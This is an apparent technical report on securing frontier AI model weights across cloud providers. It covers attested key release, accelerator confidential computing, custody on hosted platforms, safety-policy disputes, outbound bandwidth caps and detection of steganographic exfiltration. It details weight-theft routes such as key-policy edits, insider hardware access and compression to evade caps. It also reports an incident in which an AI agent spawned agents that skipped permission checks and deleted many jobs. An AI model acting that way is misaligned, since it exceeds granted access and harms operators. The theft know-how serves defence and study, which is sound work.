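The most convenient place for the key is the destination provider's own key service, which can usually check that provider's machines without extra software. But this puts the key in the same cloud as the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in S3 and edits the key's policy to gain permission to decrypt them. The provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the key service.

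Keeping the key at the source provider separates it from the encrypted checkpoint. If Amazon holds the key and Google holds the checkpoint, an intruder needs access to both clouds, and Amazon learns nothing new because the checkpoint started there. The difficulty is verifying the machine that requests the key. AWS's key service supports attestation only for Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments inside an Amazon machine, and for machines with NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual security module. A developer would need a separate program to verify a Google machine and then request the key from Amazon, and an intruder who controlled that program could also request the key.

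A developer can also run its own key server outside the clouds. Cloud administrators then can't edit the key-release policy, but the developer has to secure the server, connect it to every cloud and write correct code for checking each kind of attestation evidence. Serving machines need the key whenever they start, so an outage at the key server would stop the developer from adding serving capacity.

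AWS external key stores and Google's External Key Manager fall between these options. The developer keeps a key outside the cloud, and the cloud's key service contacts the developer's key system each time it needs that key. The cloud also adds its own layer of encryption, so unwrapping a data key takes both parties. The developer's system removes its layer first, and the cloud's service removes the last one. The data key therefore appears in plain form inside the provider's key service, and the developer still has to trust the provider with it. In return, the developer gets a separate log of requests and can disable the key. Disabling it keeps new machines from loading the weights, but machines that already hold them continue to run.

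The strictest option runs the key service inside a protected environment in the destination cloud, where it generates a key that never leaves that environment. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a 2024 RAND report on securing weights effectively requires this for its two highest security levels. This option is also the hardest to build because many such environments have no permanent storage, so a restart could erase the key.

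Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, wherever it is stored. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a machine needs to decrypt the weights. That would suit a model that runs on a fixed set of machines, but a deployment that starts new machines throughout the day would need the key service online almost constantly.

### Releasing the key to a verified machine

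A key policy that names only a cloud role would release the key to any program that controls the role. Attestation lets the policy name the software too. The machine has to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the hardware hides from the host, meaning the provider's computer and the software that manages it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the Pattern Labs paper describe much the same sequence:

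1. The developer builds the machine's software image and records its measurements, which are hashes that change if anyone alters the software. The key policy lists the approved measurements.
2. The cloud provider starts a virtual machine from that image inside a TEE, with its accelerators in confidential mode.
3. The verifier, a program that checks evidence for the key server, sends the machine a random number.
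4. The machine creates a temporary key pair. It collects signed evidence from the processor and the accelerator, tied to the random number and to the temporary public key.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, firmware versions, security settings and measurements against the policy.
6. The key server unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The machine decrypts the data key and then the weights, all inside protected memory.

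The random number prevents an intruder from replaying evidence recorded earlier. The temporary key lets the host carry the messages without being able to read the data key.

On AWS, the key's policy can require either of two sets of measurements. PCR4 and PCR12 reflect the boot software. PCR7 reflects the Secure Boot settings, including which signing keys the machine trusts, so a policy based on it can admit every image signed with a trusted key. For weights, the developer should use PCR4 and PCR12 and update the policy with each new image.

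If the developer replaces a flawed image but leaves its measurements in the policy, an intruder can start the old image, exploit the flaw and receive the key. Outdated firmware poses the same risk. Google Cloud announced in April 2026 that it had addressed a vulnerability in machines that use SEV-SNP, AMD's version of a TEE. After such a fix, the developer should raise the minimum firmware version that its policy accepts.

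The image also has to do what the developer thinks it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which two parties separately compile the same source code and get identical files, so both can confirm that the approved measurement matches the code they reviewed. The image should contain no secrets, because the host can read it. The policy must also reject machines in debug mode, which lets the host look inside them.

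NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that this design doesn't stop. Requiring two people to approve each policy change would reduce the risk.

### What each accelerator offers in late 2026

The key server can only check evidence that the destination's chips and machines produce, and this differs a great deal between suppliers.

| | NVIDIA Blackwell | Google TPU (Trillium onward) | Amazon Trainium |
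|---|---|---|---|
| Are the weights shielded from the host? | Yes, in confidential mode | Google says so for its own Private AI Compute service | Amazon's staff have no access, according to AWS, but customers must trust its host software |
| Who signs the evidence? | NVIDIA for the GPU, and usually Intel or AMD for the processor | Google | AWS |
| Can an outside key server check it? | Yes | Google has announced no way for customers to do so | Yes for the machine's software, with custom code |

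NVIDIA installs a unique signing key in each GPU at the factory. On Hopper, the previous GPU generation, confidential mode protects the GPU's memory and its connection to the processor but not the fast NVLink connections between GPUs, according to June 2026 slides from Nutanix, a data-centre software company. That is a serious gap for large models, which need many GPUs, but Blackwell closes it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts NVLink, and in which a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation succeeds.

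An outside server can check the evidence from both the processor and the GPU. In NVIDIA's design, the developer runs the key service on its own premises, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested version in which the security company Fortanix releases the model key. Intel sells an attestation service that checks the processor and GPU together. It can check GPU evidence locally, but it still needs reference values from NVIDIA.

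The confidential GPU machines on public offer are small. Google Cloud's confidential G4 machine, which became generally available on 7 August 2026, has one Blackwell GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. The company's confidential Hopper machine, described in its *From clicks to clusters*, also has one GPU. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 21 G4 machines. NVLink encryption doesn't cover the network between separate machines, so the developer's software would have to encrypt that traffic.

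The G4 also uses SEV, an older AMD technology that encrypts a machine's memory but lacks SEV-SNP's protection against tampering by the host. For SEV machines, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* relies on a virtual module that Google manages, whereas SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX can provide evidence signed by the processor. A developer that wants protection from Google itself should choose SEV-SNP or TDX.

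Nutanix puts the overhead of confidential mode on Hopper at 0–7% for steady serving of large models and 45–70% for work that constantly loads data. The overhead is small when serving a finished model because the weights load only once, but it could be much larger for reinforcement learning that loads new weights every few minutes.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a hardened TPU platform, starting with the Trillium generation, that Google considers comparable to a typical TEE. Only attested software runs on these machines, and nobody can log in to them. The system runs Gemini models on user data that Google promises not to see. Titan security chips are the root of trust for attestation, and Google's internal services check the results against internal reference values.

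In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) at the security company NCC Group report on their 100-person-day review of Google's system. They concluded that the system protects well against a malicious employee, but that Google as an organisation could still access the data by having its central authorisation service approve modified software. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

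This is a promising basis for protecting another company's weights, but no public product uses it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), which described Google Cloud's confidential computing range in June, listed Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware but no TPUs. Anthropic may have private terms that give it more than the public range.

**Trainium.** Amazon relies on the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that Nitro gives no Amazon employee a way to reach data that customers send to an accelerator, including Trainium. NCC Group reviewed the Nitro claims in 2023. Since September 2025, customers have also been able to verify the software on their Amazon machines. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of an AWS conference talk, this extends to machines with AI accelerators.

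The evidence is a document that AWS's system signs. An outside key server can check it, but AWS says customers must build the software to do so. The document covers the machine's boot software, and AWS doesn't describe a separate signed report from the Trainium chip. The design protects well against a thief with stolen credentials or a single rogue employee. It can't protect against AWS as a company, because AWS supplies the signer, the host software and the accelerator.

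A developer with a mixed fleet therefore protects some copies of the same model better than others. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the easiest one to steal, so strict key release on NVIDIA machines adds little if a TPU site receives the same weights under weaker checks. The developer could restrict its most sensitive models to chips whose evidence it can verify independently. That would be a significant constraint for Anthropic, because TPUs and Trainium chips make up much of its capacity.

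### Designs and deployments

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, wrote a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference in June 2025. The paper sets out design principles and risks and doesn't describe a system that Anthropic runs. Irregular presented it as going beyond RAND's brief recommendations on the subject.

Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026 with a plan to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It also added security goals for its own data centres and for rented machines that run without the provider's virtualisation software. The roadmap doesn't mention releasing keys after attestation, but Anthropic removes some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers. The roadmap does describe a prototype that checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would expose a swapped model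 but wouldn't prevent theft.

The most prominent deployment across two companies is Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing users' AI requests, which Apple extended to Google Cloud in June 2026. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, list Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chips among its protections. InfoQ (2026) described the rollout as a preview that would grow through the summer. Apple mainly aims to protect users' data, but the same protections can also cover weights, since both are in the same memory while the model runs.

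Other companies use it specifically to protect weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Dell and SpaceXAI protect proprietary weights this way on customers' own premises. The model's owner doesn't control the building there, just as it doesn't when weights are copied to another provider's cloud. None of these deployments is evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI protects its largest models this way across several clouds.

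### Weaknesses that remain after key release

In practice, accelerators have to compute on unencrypted data. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but NCC Group's reviewers judge them many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models. On NVIDIA's GPUs, access controls keep other software out of the memory, but *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights in that memory are unencrypted, because encrypting every memory access would add too much overhead. It proposes disguising the layout of the weights, which would make stolen memory contents harder to use.

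Exploiting a flaw in the approved software is probably a more practical attack. Measurements show which program started, but they don't change when an intruder exploits a bug in it. NVIDIA's design is not intended to protect against vulnerable inference code. The serving program should therefore be small, and the developer should limit where it can send data.

People with physical access to the machines are harder to defend against, because commercial TEEs mainly protect against software attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that Intel's original SGX design checked memory for tampering, while the later server versions use simpler, deterministic encryption. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, which gives someone tapping the memory useful patterns. An attacker who extracted a signing key from one machine could also forge evidence for a fake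 machine elsewhere and ask the key server for the weights.

Checking which physical machine signed the evidence helps against forgery. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in its system, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. A model developer could likewise release keys only to registered machines in named data centres. The provider's staff could still tamper with a registered machine, so the developer still depends on the provider's guards, cameras and staff vetting.

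The destination provider may also control the verifier. If Google runs both the machine and the service that verifies it, an intruder who controls both could approve a modified machine. Using Intel's verification service reduces this risk. Lugani and Narjala announced that the service is generally available for Confidential Space, Google's environment for running approved software on sensitive data, so customers can have Intel check a machine before they release a key. A developer with its own verifier can reduce the risk further, provided the chip maker signs the evidence. With TPUs and Trainium, the cloud provider also designs the chip, so an outside verifier would still be checking the provider's signature.

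Approved programs can also leak weights when they are combined. Suppose the host can run two approved programs on an accelerator, one that copies data between areas of its memory and one that sends results to the user. If the host can choose the addresses, it could use the first program to copy weights into the results area and the second to send them out. Both programs would pass a check of their measurements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most sensitive models, say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

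The draft describes two possible remedies. One is to merge the steps of a computation into a single program and verify that it can't leak data alone or in combination with other programs. The developer could do this without the chip maker's help, but the software would be more complicated. The other is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and its firmware checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. Ascend-CC also doesn't require the CPU to be trusted. On Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection can expose the GPU too. Developers can't add such features to chips they already rent, and Thiergart and colleagues urge them to approach manufacturers while new chips are still being designed.

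## Handing a model to another provider's serving platform

Releasing keys only to verified machines works when the developer decides which machines qualify. If a cloud provider sells the model as its own service, the provider picks the machines, runs the software that decrypts the weights and may not give the developer access to the account. The arrangements differ between Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, and sometimes between two products that offer the same model on one cloud.

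### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is the clearest case of a handover. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Bedrock has a dedicated deployment account for each model provider (the company that made the model), which the provider can't access. AWS's *Security* adds that AWS owns and manages the infrastructure behind every model on Bedrock. A listing in Bedrock's catalogue therefore means that AWS holds a copy of the weights. This includes the weights of Claude and OpenAI's closed models, since AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives rules for storing requests to both.

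A developer that can't enter the account still has to deliver the weights. A 2024 answer to *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, a question on AWS's support forum, quoted documentation about an "escrow account" to which each provider uploaded its models. Bedrock's inference account had permission to use those models, but the escrow accounts had no permission to access Bedrock. According to *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*, a summary of a 2024 conference talk, the models ran in an account that the Bedrock team owned and operated. AWS's current help article doesn't mention escrow or describe how models are delivered.

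In December 2025 Anthony Liguori, the lead engineer for Bedrock's newer serving system, Mantle, described its protections in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. The machines have no remote login tools, so AWS operators cannot sign in to them, and all software updates need a verified signature. The services that handle weights must also produce signed measurements from NitroTPM.

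Most of the post reassures customers that neither AWS staff nor the model's developer can read their prompts or the model's answers. The weights benefit too, because they are on the same machines. Liguori doesn't explain who holds the key to the stored weights, or whether a developer can check the measurements itself. Customers can still call Claude through Bedrock's older interface, so a developer should ask whether the copies behind it have the same protection as those in Mantle.

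Anthropic also sells *Claude Platform on AWS*, for which AWS handles sign-in and billing while Anthropic operates the model. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, the model runs on AWS infrastructure, but for older ones Anthropic may run it elsewhere. AWS tells customers that Anthropic processes their data "outside the AWS boundary", which is consistent with the model running on AWS infrastructure if the boundary means AWS's own services and not its data centers.

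The service's capacity is separate from Bedrock's, so at least two operators hold Claude's weights in Amazon's data centres. A thief could target whichever has the weaker defences.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

Google Cloud offers Claude in an Anthropic-managed version and a Google-managed one, which is part of Vertex AI (now called Agent Platform in the documentation). According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates the Google-managed version and governs its quotas and data handling. The list of models includes Claude Mythos 5.2, which has limited availability, so Google's custody extends to models that aren't generally available.

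Google also decides when to retire each model from its service, and its dates can differ from Anthropic's. Google still lists Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Claude Platform on AWS doesn't offer. Old weights can remain valuable to a thief, and Google's schedule affects how long they stay on serving machines.

Customers get the newest models only through endpoints that cover a broad area, such as the United States, the European Union or the whole world. Google sends each request to any region in that area with free capacity, so the weights must be available in several regions. Neither company has said where Google stores the weights or whether Anthropic can access the account that holds them. The Anthropic-managed version also runs on Google Cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, but Anthropic is in charge of the service.

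Microsoft Foundry has two options for Claude. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that in the Azure-hosted option, Azure infrastructure handles everything from the incoming request to the computation on GPUs. In the other, Anthropic's infrastructure does this work, possibly outside Azure. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference even when Azure hosts it. In the Azure-hosted option, the weights are therefore on Microsoft's hardware, but Anthropic keeps day-to-day control of the copy. Neither company specifies whose Azure account holds that copy.

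| Service | Who operates the model | Whose machines | Can Anthropic reach the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Amazon's | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon's, with possible exceptions for older workspaces | Yes, as operator |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google's | Not disclosed |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google's | Yes, as operator |
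| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Yes, as operator |
| Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented, possibly outside Azure | Yes, as operator |

A service's address does not reliably show where the weights are. In InfoQ (2026), a user explains that Claude in Foundry has a deployment in Sweden, but the deployment type is "Global Standard", so the model can run anywhere.

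OpenAI's models on Azure follow a different pattern from Claude's. For years, Microsoft's documentation has described them as hosted by Microsoft, separately from the services OpenAI runs.

### What the developer's own controls still cover

The developer's AWS organisation rules apply to the developer's accounts, and Bedrock's deployment account isn't one of them. The rules can govern steps up to and including the upload, but they can't stop someone from later copying the weights out of the deployment account. A Google-managed copy has the same problem if the project that holds it is outside the developer's perimeter.

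The developer's own CloudTrail can record the upload of the weights, but AWS doesn't give model providers access to Bedrock's service logs. An alarm about a suspicious copy would go to AWS, and the developer would depend on AWS to pass it on.

The developer also can't see how customers use the model. For Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all requests and answers for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse, and it doesn't share them with model providers. So on Bedrock, AWS has to catch anyone who sends millions of requests to collect answers for training an imitation model, a kind of theft that doesn't require the weights.

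Anthropic keeps more visibility in Foundry, where its automatic safeguards can flag content for review by its staff, even in the Azure-hosted option. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because Anthropic remains a processor of the data. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only data processor. Banks and governments therefore push developers towards the arrangement that gives developers the least visibility.

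Restrictions on the decryption key are weaker too, because the provider's software has to decrypt the weights to run them. An external key store would let the developer log and refuse the provider's requests for the key, but AWS, Google and Microsoft don't advertise this for hosted models. Some of these services let customers supply encryption keys, but those keys protect the customers' content, not the weights.

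The developer has to rely on its contract, outside audits and the provider's internal controls. A contract can require prompt notice of a breach, limits on staff access and deletion when the agreement ends, but the terms between these companies are mostly private. The certifications that providers publish are meant to protect customers' data, not model weights. Google Cloud, for example, says hosted Claude inherits its compliance with FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud security, and HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Access limits and logging also help protect weights, but passing such an audit doesn't show that the provider could stop a determined thief on the inside.

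### What safety frameworks promise about partner clouds

Anthropic has made the most specific public promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to document how models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) would meet the policy's security requirements even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic applies ASL-3 to models that could seriously help someone build chemical or biological weapons.

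Anthropic's policy aimed to protect weights from most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate espionage teams. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released its first model under ASL-3.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that November that Anthropic was probably breaking the policy. His argument, in Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, has four steps:

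1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations that could have such teams.
2. Claude is available in so many regions that its weights must be in many ordinary data centres belonging to those companies.
3. With a senior executive's approval, a provider's team could get physical access to a serving machine, for example by altering access logs or by redirecting a new copy to a different machine.
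4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from the machine's memory.

He cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference as evidence for the last step. The paper recommends protections that most data centres lacked. He also suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, but said he wasn't confident.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for clouds. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was out of scope because of the exclusion for sophisticated insiders. He doubted that the providers had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and thought the main danger at this level of capability came from individuals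 or small terrorist groups.

The disagreement was about whether a provider's employee counts as an insider. Karnofsky thought so and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka objected that the policy's wording was "internal employees", and that Karnofsky's reading would enlarge the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky replied that people outside Anthropic would still be a minority of the group, because few people at its partners had authorised access to weights. Habryka answered that the policy's test was access to the machines, which many more people have.

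Clinton's and Karnofsky's statements are compatible, but together they offer less assurance than Clinton's does alone. Anthropic applies the same standard in every cloud, but that standard doesn't cover theft by the host's privileged staff. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, turning some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. It still committed to at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models past its chemical and biological thresholds, so the meaning of ASL-3 still matters for hosted copies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for regular risk reports, external reviewers and redactions. A reviewer who can read the unredacted reports would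 be well placed to ask how each partner guards its copy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie security to a model's capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists regular outside audits among its security controls. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, based on RAND's scale, for particular capability thresholds. Requirements like these protect a copy in another company's cloud only if that company also has to meet them.

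### Whether a large host protects weights better

A handover can remove some of the most likely routes to theft. An intruder who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account still can't enter Bedrock's deployment account, and the developer's own employees can't reach the copy of the weights there. Each model provider has a separate deployment account, so a break-in at one developer shouldn't expose another's weights on the same platform.

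Providers also have defences that a developer renting machines would struggle to build. Amazon can remove login tools from an entire fleet, and NCC Group's 2023 review of the Nitro System found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims about it. A single technician with physical access to a server would have great difficulty reading its memory. Habryka's scenario is much harder to rule out because it involves a skilled team with time and the company's backing, working on hardware the company owns.

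How much risk a handover adds depends on what the provider already holds. Amazon's machines already run Claude for Anthropic, so selling it through Bedrock doesn't expose the weights to a new company. When Anthropic rents the machines, someone at Amazon would have to defeat the isolation between host and customer to read the weights. But in Bedrock, Amazon's own software decrypts them as part of normal operation, so Anthropic also has to trust the engineers who write and approve that software. If the provider held no weights before, the developer also has to rely on its administrators, buildings and suppliers.

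A government could also make a legal demand for the weights to any company that holds a copy, and might forbid that company to tell the developer. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* (2026), a security commentary, raises a similar question about customers' data, asking whether Anthropic would resist pressure from the US defence department to hand it over.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). AWS announced in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Claude Fable 5 would be back on Bedrock the next day. A host can suspend sales of a model without deleting its weights, so AWS may have held them throughout.

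## Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth

An outbound bandwidth limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Most of the defences described so far check identities, networks or software to tell a thief from an authorised user, but a bandwidth limit applies to everyone. An intruder with valid credentials still can't move the weights out faster than the limit allows, whichever route they find. If the model takes up several terabytes, a low enough limit gives the developer's security team days or months to notice the theft.

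A cap on outbound bandwidth only works if every network route out passes through it. The equipment that enforces the cap also has to be separate from the machines that hold the weights, or an intruder on those machines could switch it off. A cap also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic introduced its limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as more experimental than the other main controls, most of which follow established practice elsewhere. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and gave several reasons for them. Setting them forced its engineers to learn how data was leaving the company's systems, which helped them detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected to lower the caps over time until stealing the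 weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems. It also saw the caps as preparation for a possible move to airgapped networks, which have no outside connection.

Anthropic added in the accompanying announcement that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. The limits therefore also give the company a baseline for normal traffic.

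Anthropic said at the time that it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, but didn't specify which controls had them. It also listed security measures that outside partners must have, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access to model deployments. The list doesn't include bandwidth limits, but Anthropic didn't present it as complete.

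Later documents add little about the limits. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic no longer called them preliminary. It said they make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the 2025 goal. Anthropic repeated that sentence in a later risk document on Claude Mythos Preview, where it also acknowledged that the model occasionally gets relatively sensitive internal access.

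Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still listed the bandwidth limits among its ten main controls, according to a security blogger's reading of it (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so the limits may have exemptions that the public can't see. In the February list, only two-person approval had a redaction. Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because its new computing capacity comes from providers whose security is uneven.

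rud.is also recounts an incident that shows why a cap is useful even for a company that monitors its AI agents. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. A cap on a cluster's outbound traffic restricts what such an agent can send out whether or not anyone is watching it.

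In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow down work, and had started putting some of the necessary controls into production. It had not focused on the matching physical security.

Anthropic hasn't published the size of the cap, the systems it covers or any test results. It also hasn't said whether the limits apply at every cloud provider or whether checkpoints sent between providers are exempt.

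### How long a theft would take

A site that serves users can't have a cap of zero, because it has to send out answers. Suppose it sends 1 terabyte a day and the developer sets the cap at that level. This is an illustrative figure, equal to an average of 93 megabits per second, or roughly a thousandth of the speed of the fastest private links between clouds. The time a thief needs is then:

days = size of the stolen copy ÷ (daily cap × share of the cap the thief uses)

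For a 2-terabyte model and a thief who uses 1% of the permitted traffic, this gives 2 ÷ (1 × 0.01) = 200 days.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but their versions have to work efficiently straight away, whereas a thief can use computing power to repair a damaged copy later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that this makes compression of 16 to 100 times possible with little loss of quality.

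| Stolen copy | Size | Using 1% of the cap | Using 10% | Using all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 TB | 200 days | 20 days | 2 days |
| Compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 2 days | 4.8 hours | 29 minutes |

The evidence is much better for the lower end of that range. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, a factor of about 14 rather than 16 if the original used 16 bits. After a repair step that used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. The evidence for the upper end is a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed very little when compressed to 0.1 bits each, a factor of 160. That test compared the restored weights with the originals and didn't measure how well the model answered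 questions. Larger models did seem easier to compress, which would make bandwidth limits less effective for companies with the largest models.

A shorter theft is also less likely to be noticed. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance of detecting the theft each day, so a thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − daily chance)^days. If the daily chance is 5% and the thief uses 1% of the cap, stealing the uncompressed weights succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts. Compressing the weights 16 times raises the chance of success to 53%, and compressing them 100 times raises it to 90%. The assumption is crude, since a thief who uses 10% of the traffic is surely easier to spot than one who uses 1%. But the calculation shows why the developer has to set the cap according to the model's compressed size rather than its size on disk.

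The same researchers compared three defences that work on the model itself. One makes the weights harder to compress, another periodically changes the system to make them harder to find, and the third hides a pattern in the weights, called a forensic watermark, that identifies a stolen copy. They considered all three promising and preferred the watermark because it is effective and cheap.

A watermark could be particularly useful to a developer with weights in several clouds, although it doesn't prevent theft. If each provider's copy had its own mark, the developer could tell which copy had leaked. Because the copies would differ, the developer would need a separate list of checksums for each provider.

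### Making answers smaller

The developer can also slow a thief down by lowering the cap, if legitimate answers take up less space. A machine inside the secured area would compress each answer, and a machine outside would restore it before it reached the user. The outside machine can do this with a small language model that doesn't need to be secret.

Ordinary file compression reduces most text to about a third of its size, and language models can reduce some text to about a tenth. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), two of whose five authors work at Anthropic, describes several improvements. Adapting the compressing model to the subject of the text halved the compressed size with no loss of wording. Having a model rewrite its answer briefly and then compressing the rewrite reduced the text to about 3% of its original size.

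If text is compressed to 3% of its original size, the site in the example needs to send 30 gigabytes a day. A thief using 1% of that traffic would need 417 days to take the weights if they were compressed 16 times, or 67 days if they were compressed 100 times. If the site already uses ordinary compression, the saving is about 11 times, not 33. Rewriting also changes what users receive, so the developer would have to use the exact method for legal text and other work where the wording matters.

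The most extreme method in the paper sends ten bits per response. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts a response, asks the more capable Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises it. Only Opus's ten answers have to leave the secured area, because a copy of Haiku outside can work out the questions itself. The method solved 23% to 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right on standard tests, and 7% to 38% on harder tests.

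Much of that gain came from letting Haiku try again. On primary-school maths problems, it corrected 23% of its errors when Opus answered the questions and 19% when it answered them itself. On 34 problems from a maths competition, it did slightly better without Opus. Ten bits can't yet replace a full answer from the larger model, and a developer planning its caps should count on the 3% figure at best.

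These savings apply to text. Ten pages of text is about 30 kilobytes, while half an hour of speech at 24 kilobits per second is 5.4 megabytes, or 180 times as much. A site that produces speech, images or video therefore needs a much higher cap. For speech, the developer could send text out of the secured area and convert it to audio afterwards.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who stays under the cap still has to get the data past whoever inspects the traffic. One method is steganography, which hides data inside something ordinary. The thief opens accounts with the service, takes control of a machine that runs the model, and alters the wording of the model's answers to those accounts to encode pieces of the weights.

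*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect weight exfiltration. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one using a pseudo-random number. The process can be repeated from the same starting number, called a seed, so a second server with the same weights and seed can work out which token the first should have chosen.

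The two servers don't always produce the same tokens, because slightly different hardware and software round numbers differently. The check therefore scores how likely each token is to result from ordinary rounding differences. An intruder who changes tokens to carry data produces too many unlikely ones. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

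In the example, 0.5% of 1 terabyte is 5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, even a thief in full control of the serving machines would need 400 days to steal the original weights, 25 days for a copy compressed 16 times and 4 days for one compressed 100 times. If the developer also shrinks the answers to 30 gigabytes a day, it can rely on the lower of the two limits but can't assume the gains multiply.

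Rinberg and colleagues expect the check to add little computation, since a server can check text several times faster than it can write it. But the checking server needs its own copy of the weights, and it has to run on isolated hardware and software so that one break-in doesn't compromise both servers. The method also doesn't catch a model that reveals its weights while running normally, because the checking server would produce the same output. The tests covered models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in the example.

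Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both this paper and the one on compressing answers. Anthropic also has a related prototype, running on production traffic, that ties outputs to a particular set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company wanted it to detect attackers who modify a model after training. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't said that it uses these checks to limit how much data can leave in answers.

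### Checkpoints that have to cross the cap

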